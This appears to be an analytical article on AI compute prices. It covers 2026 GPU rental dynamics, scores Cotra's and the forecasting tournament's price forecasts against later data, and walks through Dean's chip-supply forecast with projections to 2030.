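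The way companies buy compute made the price rise steeper. 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese report on SemiAnalysis's data, explains that five-year contracts took almost all new capacity for most of the year. AI laboratories also renewed their old H100 and H200 contracts. Everyone else had to compete for the few chips left. The indexes for shorter rentals therefore cover a small part of the market, and the average price that AI developers paid for compute probably rose much less than the indexes did.

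### Which price does a forecast predict?

Compute can become more expensive to rent even as chips offer more speed per dollar of purchase price, because the ratio of rent to purchase price isn't constant. If speed per dollar of purchase price rises by 40 per cent but the ratio of rent to purchase price rises by 60 per cent, a dollar of rent buys 12.5 per cent less compute (1.4 ÷ 1.6 = 0.875).

In late November 2026, a B300 rented for 3.7 times as much as an H100 but did only 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations, so renters got 38 per cent less arithmetic per dollar from the B300. Many would still have chosen it because it can serve far more AI agents at once. But a forecaster who used its rent to measure progress in FLOP per dollar would conclude that chips had got worse.

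A forecast of rents needs an assumption about scarcity as well as technology. A B300 rents for $10.85, about three times the long-run cost estimated above. Suppose the long-run cost per FLOP falls in line with price-performance growth of 40 per cent a year. This assumption is somewhat optimistic, because buildings and power equipment don't improve that fast.

| Rent in 2031, relative to long-run cost | Improvement in FLOP per rental dollar, 2026–2031 |
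|---|---|
| Three times, as in late 2026 | 5 times |
| Equal | 16 times |
| Half | 32 times |

The technology is the same in every row. A forecaster who starts from a shortage price and assumes the shortage will end should predict growth of about 74 per cent a year, much faster than chips improve. A forecast starting from October 2025 would differ, because an H100 then rented for $1.70 an hour, already close to the earlier estimate of $1.69 an hour for owning one, excluding the cost of the building, staff and financing.

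For a developer with its own data centres, the purchase price of chips and how long they stay in service matter most. A start-up that rents for a year at a time needs a forecast of one-year contract prices. Advertised prices are a poor substitute for the figures either of them needs.

### What would bring rents down?

New supply had begun to lower some rental prices by the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell by 10 per cent in November, the first monthly fall on record for most of these contracts. 凤凰网 lists three sources of new capacity: more than 600 megawatts from Nvidia and its cloud partners, up to 3 gigawatts that SpaceX is building, and about 300 megawatts that foreign customers had to give up under new US export rules. This capacity could hold about 1.9 million chips if all of them were GB300s, although SpaceX will probably keep some of its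 share for itself.

SpaceX has cut its prices for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what large customers such as Anthropic and Google pay. Anthropic has decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX资讯 reports that SpaceX is offering those chips for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, 23 per cent below the market rate at the time. SpaceX therefore seems to expect lower rents.

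Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded to SemiAnalysis's figures by saying that rents were falling only for groups of fewer than 5,000 chips without fast networks, and were still rising steeply for large, well-connected clusters. Musk is not impartial, since SpaceX rents out compute, but SpaceX was also trying to rent GB300s for its own use. Its only timing requirement was that the chips already be running, which fits a shortage that is worst for immediate delivery.

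Contract prices also suggest that rents will ease rather than collapse. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* cites figures from the data company Silicon Data showing that, between May and November, B200 rents rose by 28 per cent for short-term rentals, 22 per cent for 12-month contracts and 14 per cent for 24-month contracts. If the 12-month and 24-month rates were equal in May, the November contracts imply a second-year rent only 6 per cent above May's level (2 × 114 − 122 = 106, with May at 100). Buyers and sellers apparently expected most of the increase to disappear within a year or so.

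Rents could fall further if demand weakened. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, shows that the price of tokens fell in 2026 while GPU rents rose. Usage surged, but growth in what businesses spent on AI slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most. What an AI company can afford to pay for a chip depends on its revenue per chip-hour:

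revenue per hour = tokens per hour × price per token

If the price per token halves while better software triples the tokens per hour, revenue per hour rises by 50 per cent and the company can pay more rent. If output grows by only half, revenue falls by a quarter. SemiAnalysis expected customers to keep buying at higher prices because AI tools returned five to ten times their cost. Kharazian's observation is consistent with those returns, but suggests that businesses can get them from cheaper models.

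Two articles in The Information offer some evidence that the build-out could end in oversupply. *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply" in late November, and *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say that some AI start-ups have rented too much. Start-ups committed to years of payments gain from subletting at almost any rent, so they could push prices down quickly.

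A shortage makes overbuilding more likely. SemiAnalysis describes cloud companies ordering hardware early because they expect prices to rise, which makes the hardware scarcer still. When rents stop rising, the companies no longer have that reason to order, but the chips they have already ordered keep arriving. In the example with four groups of users, raising supply from 100 to 150 chips would bring the university laboratory into the market and cut the rent from $6 to $2. A real glut could similarly push rents well below the cost of new capacity, and they would stay there until demand caught up or owners retired their older chips.

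However, the fall in late 2026 was small compared with the rise before it. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reported in early December that B200 rents on Ornn's index had risen from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour in three months, and that a provider could recover the cost of its chips in about nine months. Nine months of continuous rental at $8.92 an hour brings in around $59,000 before running costs, which is roughly the price of a B200 with its share of a server and network. Returns that high give providers a strong incentive to keep building, which makes a later fall in rents more likely.

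中财网 also warns that Nvidia could sell more chips than data centres have room and power for. Chips that haven't been installed can't be rented out, so such a glut would lower the purchase price of accelerators long before it lowered rental prices.

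## How did forecasts that extrapolated a price trend turn out?

Few published forecasts of the price of compute are both precise and old enough to check. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast the price for 2025 as part of a 2020 model of AI timelines, and revised the figure in 2022. Also in 2022, participants in a forecasting tournament predicted the price for the end of 2024. Researchers define the price in different ways, and each of these three forecasts is the most accurate under at least one of their definitions.

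### Cotra's three numbers

In Cotra's 2020 forecast, a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, the price of compute then halves every 2.5 years, and FLOP per dollar eventually levels off at 10²⁴.

The first number is an extrapolation from 2020. Cotra used Nvidia's V100, which rented for about $1 an hour, and assumed that developers achieved a third of its peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. That gives 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Cotra's figure for 2020 was a round 10¹⁷, which rises to 4 × 10¹⁷ by 2025 if the price halves twice.

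The halving time was a compromise between two trends. Prices had fallen more slowly from 2008 to 2018 than in earlier decades, and Cotra thought the recent data were probably more informative because they were likely to reflect diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the faster trend had lasted much longer and continued through more than one change of hardware, so it seemed wrong to extend ten slow years over the rest of the century. The measurements available at the time also left a lot of room for judgement, because they varied with the type of arithmetic. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimated that prices were halving every 5.1 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 3.0 years for 16-bit arithmetic and 1.5 years for 16-bit operations that multiply and add in one step (equivalent to tenfold drops in 17, 10 and 5 years).

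Cotra also listed possible sources of future gains. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, the list has a factor of three from better transistors, a factor of six from specialised chips, and three factors of two that depend on chip designs becoming stable. If they did, manufacturers could spread their research costs over more years, buyers could keep each chip for longer, and production could become more efficient. Together these give a 144-fold improvement in about 20 years, or a doubling every 2.8 years. So far, Nvidia's designs haven't stabilised and its launch prices have risen, so nearly all the improvement has come from faster chips rather than cheaper ones.

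The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar allows about six more orders of magnitude of progress by 2100, half as many as in the previous 60 years. If the halving time stayed constant, FLOP per dollar would reach the cap in 2078, so the cap hardly affects a forecast for 2050. The cap is also about 250 times the FLOP that a dollar of electricity could power at the efficiency ceiling Ho and colleagues estimated for standard digital chips. However, Cotra expected new kinds of hardware, such as optical computing, to overcome the limits of silicon eventually.

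Cotra said the hardware forecasts were the estimates in the report "most likely to be knowably mistaken". Other inputs were more uncertain, but the hardware forecasts were easier to improve, because the chip industry publishes detailed forecasts of its own costs and Cotra had neither read them nor interviewed any hardware experts.

### The 2022 revision

The first error Cotra found was about 2020 itself. Cotra (2022), in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, concluded that the figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar had been almost ten times too low for that year, for three reasons:

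- The V100 was on its way out. Its successor, the A100, came out in 2020 and provided two to three times as much compute per dollar.
- Large companies paid two to three times less than the public rental price.
- Utilisation had improved from about a third to about a half.

Multiplying the corrections gives:

2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 9.4

9.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020 × 4 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025

The correction raised Cotra's forecast for 2025 almost tenfold, although the assumed halving time stayed at 2.5 years. At that rate, the correction equals eight years of progress.

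### What the tournament's forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting competitions) and 89 experts on topics related to existential risk. They worked in teams, exchanged arguments in writing and could update their forecasts until the end of October.

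Just over 30 superforecasters forecast the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of a billion FLOP/s on a widely used processor at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) converts their answers into FLOP per dollar, the units of Cotra's model. The median for 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷, with a 90 per cent range of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸. The medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that the price halves every 4.1 years.

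Many forecasters based their answers for 2024 only on an outdated price list in a Wikipedia article that the question's description referred to. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had relied on faulty data. As a result, some participants predicted prices for 2024 that were worse than what buyers could already get in 2022.

The old data also make the halving time of 4.1 years hard to interpret, because Hadshar inferred it from the answers for 2024 and 2050. The median for 2050 was about 5.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar. If the 2024 figure had been 1.9 × 10¹⁸ and the 2050 figure the same, the implied halving time would have been 5.3 years. But forecasters who learned that compute was already cheaper than they thought would probably have changed their 2050 answers too.

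Some participants expected slow progress because of physical limits, the weakening of Moore's law or a war over Taiwan. One team suggested FLOP/s might stop rising while designers focused on memory, which is close to what has since happened with chips for running AI models.

The tournament's superforecasters also predicted, at the median, that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million and that spending would then double every 8.4 years. GPT-4 had probably passed that figure in 2022, since Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware and energy for its final training run cost $40 million. Cotra had predicted a $1 billion run by 2025, but considered this a little less likely in the 2022 update. The superforecasters expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed for a standard image-recognition task every 1.6 years, faster than the 2 to 3.5 years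 in Cotra's model.

### Scoring the forecasts

One way to score the forecasts is to use the earlier H100 example, with the chip alone costing $26,000 and running for four years in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation, the figure that Dean also uses. A dollar then buys 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Cotra's 2020 forecast was 4.8 times too low, and the 2022 revision was 2.0 times too high. The tournament's median was 2.8 times too low, and the actual value fell outside its 90 per cent range. On this basis, Cotra's revision was the most accurate of the three, but not by much.

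The other rows change one or more of these assumptions.

| Basis for 2025 | FLOP per dollar | Cotra, 2020 | Cotra, 2022 | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chip alone | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 4.8 times too low | 2.0 times too high | 2.8 times too low |
| Six years of use | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | 7.3 times too low | 1.3 times too high | 4.2 times too low |
| 18% utilisation | 0.87 × 10¹⁸ | 2.2 times too low | 4.4 times too high | 1.2 times too low |
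| 8-bit arithmetic | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ | 9.7 times too low | About right | 5.5 times too low |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 0.13 × 10¹⁸ | 3.1 times too high | 29 times too high | 5.4 times too high |
| GB200 chip alone | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 8.5 times too low | 1.1 times too high | 4.9 times too low |
| H100 with server, network and energy | 0.85 × 10¹⁸ | 2.1 times too low | 4.4 times too high | 1.2 times too low |
| H100 rented at $2 an hour | 0.72 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 times too low | 5.3 times too high | About right |

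These values are in 2025 dollars. Converting them to the forecasts' 2020 and 2021 dollars would raise them by about a fifth to a quarter, but the same forecast would still come closest in each row.

The revision looks accurate when the price covers only the chip, and the tournament's median does when it also covers everything around the chip. Cotra's original figure does best in the 32-bit row, but that row is the least relevant to AI today. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI*, developers now probably train their largest models mainly in 8 bits. If so, the 8-bit row deserves more weight, and the revision does better.

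The tournament's good scores are partly luck, because two errors roughly cancel out. The forecasters were too pessimistic about chips, and the question left out the cost of the server, network and building. It covered only the purchase price of a widely used processor, which could be a gaming card. A $270 card on sale in 2023 offered about 7.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar in the 32-bit format. At 40 per cent utilisation over four years, that is 3.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, nearly six times the median forecast for 2024.

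Cotra's model, however, is based on the full price that a large developer pays, so the last two rows are closer to what the revision was meant to predict. Two of the revision's three corrections had become too optimistic by 2025. A discount of 2.5 times was plausible in 2020, but by 2025 an H100 rented for not much more than it cost to own. Large training runs also often achieved about 40 per cent utilisation, not 50. Without the discount and at 40 per cent utilisation, the revised forecast would have been 1.2 × 10¹⁸, or 1.7 times the rental figure. Replacing the H100 with a GB200, which offers about 1.8 times as much performance per dollar, roughly closes the remaining gap.

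In 2023, Hadshar concluded that Cotra's revision and the tournament forecast were both already too low, so the revision, as the higher of the two, was bound to prove more accurate. This conclusion relied on Epoch AI's estimate that the best GPU at the time provided about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. But that estimate was for a purchased GPU, a basis that favours the revision. Hadshar also suggested that discounts for large buyers explained most of the difference between the two forecasts. They differ by a factor of 5.4, so discounts that cut prices by a factor of two to three would still leave a factor of about two, which may come from the old data.

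Cotra's growth rate proved more accurate than either of the starting figures. In 2020, a server with eight A100s cost $199,000, so a dollar spent on it bought 6.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation over four years. If the server adds as much to the price of a GB200 as it did in the systems that Cottier and colleagues examined, a dollar bought about 2.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in late 2025. That is a 3.3-fold improvement, or about fourfold after inflation. Cotra's halving time implies a fourfold improvement in five years.

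A comparison of two machines is weak evidence for a doubling time near 2.5 years, but Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* and the work of Del Sozzo and colleagues also support it, with doubling times of two to three years. The tournament's 4.1 years is longer than any of these. It could still be right, since it covers the period up to 2050 and progress may slow down.

### How far the price moves the date

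Cotra's model estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Because nobody knows how much compute that takes, Cotra combined six estimates based on biology, such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up or the computation of all nervous systems during evolution. Epoch AI's summary of the model gives medians ranging from about 10²⁸ FLOP for the first to 10⁴¹ for the second. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that the combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

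With Cotra's 2020 inputs, the chance that the necessary compute is affordable by 2050 is about 46 per cent. When Hadshar substituted the superforecasters' medians for price, spending and algorithms, the chance fell to about 20 per cent, and the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090. Most of the change came from the halving time of the price and the doubling time of spending, and spending had the larger effect.

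A simplified calculation shows how the price of compute and investment interact. It leaves out algorithms and starting levels, and estimates how long the compute that the largest project can afford would take to grow a millionfold.

| Price halves every | Spending doubles every | Years to a millionfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years (Cotra) | 2.5 years (Cotra) | 25 |
| 4.1 years (tournament) | 2.5 years (Cotra) | 31 |
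| 2.5 years (Cotra) | 8.4 years (tournament) | 38 |
| 4.1 years (tournament) | 8.4 years (tournament) | 55 |

The slower price trend adds 6 years if spending grows quickly and 17 years if it grows slowly. The price trend matters more when spending grows slowly because most of the growth in compute then has to come from cheaper compute. It would also matter more later in the century in Cotra's own model, which caps spending at 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP and also limits algorithmic progress.

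An error in today's price has a smaller effect than an error in the trend. The 2022 correction of 9.4 times equals eight years of progress if only the price improves. But at Cotra's rates for the years after 2025, price, spending and algorithms together raise effective compute by about 2.3 times a year, so the same correction equals less than three years of progress. Cotra's median moved from 2050 to 2040 in 2022, but mainly for other reasons. The update lists its reasons for shorter timelines roughly in order of importance, and the price correction is last. The first is that AI might transform the world once it could automate most AI research, which Cotra thought would take a smaller model than automating science as a whole.

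Most of the superforecasters' scepticism about transformative AI had little to do with the price of compute. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35 per cent chance that the necessary compute is affordable by 2070. When asked directly, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75 per cent chance of transformative AI by then, although the survey defined it more strictly, as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15 per cent.

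### Why later reviews blame algorithms

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's model and its 2023 successor by Davidson with what has happened since. It draws on John Crox's review of Davidson's model, which used Epoch AI's measurements. Both models were fairly close on the price of compute and on spending. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which was about 30 per cent a year in the models and about 200 per cent in Epoch AI's data.

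Cotra relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, or 68 per cent progress a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could work directly on a narrow task like image recognition. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research instead found faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers had already made most of the gains. The tournament forecast a halving every 1.6 years, or 54 per cent progress a year, which was also too slow but closer than Cotra's forecast.

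Errors in the yearly growth rate compound. If price-performance grows by 40 per cent a year instead of Cotra's 32 per cent, the forecast is off by a factor of 1.3 after five years. If algorithms improve threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold, the forecast is off by a factor of 65 over the same period.

Whether Cotra's spending forecast was too high or too low depends on the period. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to double every six months until 2025, and about every 2 to 2.5 years after that. In Astral Codex Ten's figures, training compute grew 3.6-fold a year, which is slower than Cotra expected before 2025 and about twice as fast as the rates for later years imply. Astral Codex Ten also writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while it actually grew 10.7-fold. The 3.6 seems to be a slip, since it is the article's own figure for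 actual growth without algorithmic progress. The models' rates imply about 2.3 to 2.5, so the forecasts were further off than the article suggests.

These reviews are consistent with Hadshar's finding that the price trend strongly affects the date. Hadshar compared Cotra's price forecast with the tournament's, which was very different, while the reviews compared Cotra's with measurements, which were close to it. An input can have a large effect on a model and still cause little of its error if the forecaster happened to get it about right. If Cotra had used the tournament's halving time, the price would have caused more error.

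The two comparisons also cover different lengths of time. Prices that halve every 2.5 years and prices that halve every 4.1 years differ by a factor of 1.7 after five years and about 220 after 50 years. Hadshar's runs of the model continue to 2100, so this difference builds up over decades. The reviews have only about five years of data, too little for an error of this size in the price trend to be noticeable next to the error in algorithms.

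Reviews of growth rates also leave out errors in the starting level, including the tenfold error that Cotra corrected in 2022. But with effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, an error of that size moves a forecast date by only about one year.

A forecast can depend more on the amount of compute required than on all of these inputs. With updated figures, Davidson's model gives a date for full automation of about 2030 instead of about 2040. Faster growth in compute and algorithms accounts for only around half of the change, and the rest comes from a new estimate that full automation needs about 5,000 times less compute than Davidson had assumed. Price-performance alone, growing at 40 per cent a year, would take 25 years to improve by that factor.

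## How does a forecast built from chip supply work?

Cotra and the tournament's participants treated FLOP per dollar as a single quantity. It depends on how much computation a piece of silicon can do, the cost of making that silicon into a chip, and the seller's markup. A forecast built from chip supply estimates these separately, along with how much silicon the industry can turn into AI chips. Dean published such a forecast in April 2025 for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027.

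### Separating silicon from price

Chip factories process silicon wafers of a standard size, so area is a natural measure of what they produce. Two equations connect it to compute and price:

computing power produced = performance per unit of area × area produced

price of computing power = production cost per unit of area ÷ (performance per unit of area × (1 − gross margin))

Take Nvidia's B200, which costs about $6,400 to make. It contains two pieces of silicon of about 800 square millimetres each, roughly the size of an H100's, so an H100-sized area costs $3,200 with its memory and packaging. In 16-bit arithmetic the B200 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, which makes each piece worth 1.25 H100-equivalents. At a gross margin of 80 per cent, the price is:

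3,200 ÷ (1.25 × 0.20) = $12,800 per H100-equivalent

If Nvidia cut its margin to 60 per cent, the price would halve to $6,400. A forecaster who multiplies spending by FLOP per dollar would see price-performance double and predict twice as much compute from the same spending. But the factories would make no more silicon, and each piece would be no faster. In a supply forecast, output stays the same and the lower price shows up as a lower margin. This also makes it clear that margin cuts can't keep lowering the price for long, because halving it again would require a margin of 20 per cent.

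The two methods also differ when spending rises faster than supply. If buyers double their budgets but factories can make only 65 per cent more chips, multiplying the new budget by the old FLOP per dollar overstates how much compute buyers will get. The supply method limits output to what the factories can make, so the extra money raises prices.

### The forecast for AI 2027

Dean first estimated how fast performance per unit of chip area would grow. Dean forecast that Nvidia's Rubin GPU would reach 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, six times the H100's speed, with 2.4 times as much silicon. That is a 2.5-fold gain per unit of area over three years, or about 1.35-fold a year, which matches the historical trend Dean took from Epoch AI.

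Most of this gain had yet to happen. The B200 had improved on the H100 by only 1.25 times per unit of area, because TSMC makes both on the same class of process. Dean expected Rubin's move to a 3-nanometre process to add another factor of 1.7. The forecast applies the trend for Nvidia's leading chips to the whole market, on the grounds that Google's TPUs and other chips depend on the same advances at TSMC.

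The area of AI chips depends on three inputs, and the scarcest one sets the limit.

**Wafers.** Dean estimated that TSMC made about 2.5 million wafers on its most advanced processes in 2023, enough for 70 million working H100-sized chips at 28 per wafer. AI used the capacity for about 2 million of those chips, or 3 per cent. AI chip makers could therefore expand for several years by taking capacity from other products, and Dean didn't expect wafers to limit output before 2028.

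**Packaging.** TSMC uses a process called CoWoS to join an accelerator's silicon and memory. CoWoS capacity grew about 2.5-fold in 2024, and TSMC planned growth of 1.6-fold a year through 2026. Dean expected TSMC to beat that plan and double capacity each year, but divided this growth factor by 1.2 because newer packages are harder to make, which gives growth of about 1.65-fold a year.

Dean used the same calculation for high-bandwidth memory. Production had grown 2.5-fold in 2024, and SK Hynix, the largest supplier, projected that demand would grow 1.6-fold. Dean assumed that output would double each year, reduced by the same factor of 1.2 to account for taller memory stacks, which are harder to make.

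The computing power produced grows about 2.2-fold a year (1.35 × 1.65). The table shows Dean's main figures. The last row, which is not in the forecast, is the cost per H100-equivalent multiplied by performance per unit of area.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.90 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Area produced, in H100-sized chips | 3 million | 5.5 million | 9 million | 16 million | 25 million |
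| H100-equivalents produced | 2 million | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $50,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Cost per H100-sized area | $33,000 | $36,000 | $30,500 | $32,800 | $36,000 |

Dean calls the cost per H100-equivalent the "total cost of ownership", but it covers only computing hardware, including servers and networking. It leaves out buildings, cooling and power equipment.

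This cost falls 3.3-fold between 2023 and 2027, which matches a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chips compounded over four years. In effect, the forecast holds the cost per unit of area flat, at $30,500 to $36,000, and attributes all the saving to better chips. The cost per unit of area includes the seller's margin, so it could stay flat because nothing changes or because a lower margin offsets more expensive memory. The forecast doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

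In a footnote, Dean predicts that competition for chips will raise prices and limit the improvement in FLOP per dollar to 1.2-fold in 2027. His main table has a larger improvement that year, 1.33-fold, as the cost falls from $20,000 to $15,000. With the footnote's figure, the 2027 cost would be about $16,700.

### How the forecast compares with 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The total had tripled in a year, which implies sales of about 13 million in 2025. New compute in 2025 was 2.7 times as much as in 2024, so 2024 sales were about 4.9 million.

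Comparing costs takes more steps. Dividing $26,000 by the average performance per dollar in Epoch AI's quarterly data gives a chip price per H100-equivalent of $29,500 in 2023, $24,000 in 2024 and $12,500 in 2025, all in 2025 dollars. Cost shares and server ratios from Cottier and colleagues suggest that including the server and network multiplies these prices by 1.7 to 2.0.

| Year | Output: forecast | Output: estimate | Cost: forecast | Cost: estimate |
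|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 million | 1.3 million | $50,000 | $51,000–60,000 |
| 2024 | 5 million | 4.9 million | $40,000 | $41,000–49,000 |
| 2025 | 11 million | 13 million | $25,000 | $22,000–26,000 |
| 2026 | 25 million | about 33 million | $20,000 | $19,000–23,000 |

The 2026 estimates are provisional. The output figure assumes that full-year sales grow about 2.5-fold, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2024. The cost figure uses the GB300 at its 2025 price because Epoch AI's price series ends that year.

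The largest percentage error is for 2023, which was before Dean wrote the forecast. Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures add up to 1.1 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia that year, close to Dean's 1.2 million. But they include only about 0.2 million from Google, whereas Dean attributed most of the other 0.8 million in the forecast to Google's TPUs.

The cost forecast for 2025 looks very accurate, although this depends on the unit of compute. Dean and Epoch AI's price series both multiply speed by the number of bits, so they include the benefit of the GB300's fast 4-bit mode. Epoch AI's output figures use only 8-bit speed. Buyers spent about $196 billion on chips in 2025, or $15,000 for each of the 13 million H100-equivalents measured by 8-bit speed. Servers and networking bring the cost of each to between $26,000 and $31,000, somewhat above the forecast.

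The forecast may have been further off for costs that include the data centre. Dean expected total spending of $400 billion on AI data centres in 2025, or about $36,000 per H100-equivalent produced. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, built for Anthropic, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and capital costs of $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. That is $50,000 each, though a single site isn't enough to judge the average.

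The forecast underestimated investment. Dean expected spending on AI data centres to reach $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that AI capital spending would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year. Companies therefore seem to have bought more compute than Dean expected, at roughly the forecast cost per unit.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) also found that compute growth was mostly on pace. The possible exception was the largest training run, because the group doubted that any company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The group was grading its own scenario, but Epoch AI's figures support its conclusion about total compute.

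### Why supply grew faster than expected

The three inputs grew at different rates. The table uses estimates from the *Methodology* for Epoch AI's data on chip components. The AI shares are the combined shares of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

| Input | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | AI share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers produced | 2.5 million | 3.8 million | 1.5 times | about 10% |
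| Packaging capacity at year-end, wafers a month | 35,000–40,000 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 times | about 87% |
| High-bandwidth memory, market value | $18 billion | $35 billion | 1.9 times | about 90% |

Packaging and memory each grew by slightly less than the doubling that Dean assumed. But AI chip makers took a larger share of the memory, up from about 66 per cent in 2024. The value of the memory they used therefore rose 2.7-fold, from $12 billion to $31.5 billion, while the memory market grew only 1.9-fold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) attributes the shift partly to US export controls, which closed off the Chinese market and left more memory for American designers.

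This was a one-off gain in supply. AI chip makers' share of memory can grow from 66 per cent to 90 per cent, but after that they can use more memory only if suppliers produce more. A forecaster who extended the 2.7-fold growth would make the same mistake as one who extended a gain from specialised chips.

It's less clear how much of the extra compute in 2025 came from more silicon and how much from better silicon. AI's share of advanced wafers rose from 7.1 to about 10 per cent while total production grew, so the number of wafers used for AI chips rose about 2.2-fold. Since computing power grew 2.7-fold, performance per wafer rose only 1.25-fold. The earlier chip count implies a larger gain. With each Blackwell counted twice, the number of chips grew by 59 per cent in a year while computing power grew 2.9-fold, so performance per piece of silicon rose 1.8-fold.

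The wafer figures include chips that Nvidia made but hadn't sold, among them about 700,000 H200s in stock and 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that export controls kept from Chinese buyers. In the chip count, a small TPU counts the same as an H100. Dean's growth factors of 1.65 for area and 1.35 for performance lie between the two sets of results, so the data don't show which factor was too low.

Rubin's published speeds are mixed evidence on performance per unit of area. Rubin runs at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, a third slower than Dean predicted. Each of its two large pieces of silicon is 2.0 times as fast as an H100, compared with the predicted 2.5. But in 8-bit arithmetic, each piece is 4.4 times as fast, well above the prediction.

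### A projection to 2030

In 2025, a GB300 cost $26,000 for the chip alone and counted as 2.33 H100-equivalents, so each H100-equivalent cost about $11,200. The average for all chips sold in late 2025 was almost the same. If price-performance grows 1.35-fold a year, it improves 4.5-fold in five years and the price per H100-equivalent falls to $2,500. At 1.49-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025, it improves 7.3-fold and the price falls to about $1,500.

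The supply method can show what would have to happen for the faster rate to continue. If performance per unit of area grows 1.35-fold a year and production cost per unit of area stays flat, the remaining factor of 1.6 has to come from lower margins or cheaper custom chips.

To include both, suppose that Nvidia's margin is now 80 per cent, so its customers pay five times the production cost. Suppose also that custom chips cost as much to make per unit of performance, and that their owners pay 2.5 times that cost, as Google does if Broadcom's margin is 60 per cent. The average markup is then:

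average price ÷ production cost = (1 − c) ÷ (1 − m) + 2.5 × c

Here m is Nvidia's margin and c is the share of computing power that comes from custom chips. For simplicity, the formula treats all other chips as Nvidia's. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of sales by designer, puts Google and Amazon at 1.2 million of the roughly 4.5 million H100-equivalents sold in the last quarter of 2025, or 26 per cent. The average markup is therefore 4.35.

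The scenarios below are illustrative. The middle one keeps Dean's growth rate for performance and changes nothing else.

| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in performance per unit of area | 1.20 times | 1.35 times | 1.45 times |
| Yearly change in production cost per unit of area | +10% | 0% | −5% |
| Nvidia's gross margin in 2030 | 85% | 80% | 60% |
| Custom chips' share of computing power in 2030 | 20% | 26% | 50% |
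| Price per H100-equivalent in 2030 | $9,700 | $2,500 | $780 |
| Improvement since 2025 | 1.2 times | 4.5 times | 14 times |

In the slow scenario, a piece of silicon becomes 2.5 times as fast by 2030, but higher costs and margins absorb nearly all of the gain, so the price of compute barely falls. The scenario is unlikely because all of its assumptions have to hold at once, but each is plausible by itself. For example, performance could grow more slowly because number formats have little or no room left to shrink, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

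The next table starts from the middle scenario's $2,500 and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Price with slow value | Price with fast value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per unit of area | $4,500 | $1,750 | 2.6 |
| Nvidia's margin | $3,200 | $1,440 | 2.2 |
| Production cost per unit of area | $4,020 | $1,930 | 2.1 |
| Share of custom chips | $2,580 | $2,150 | 1.2 |

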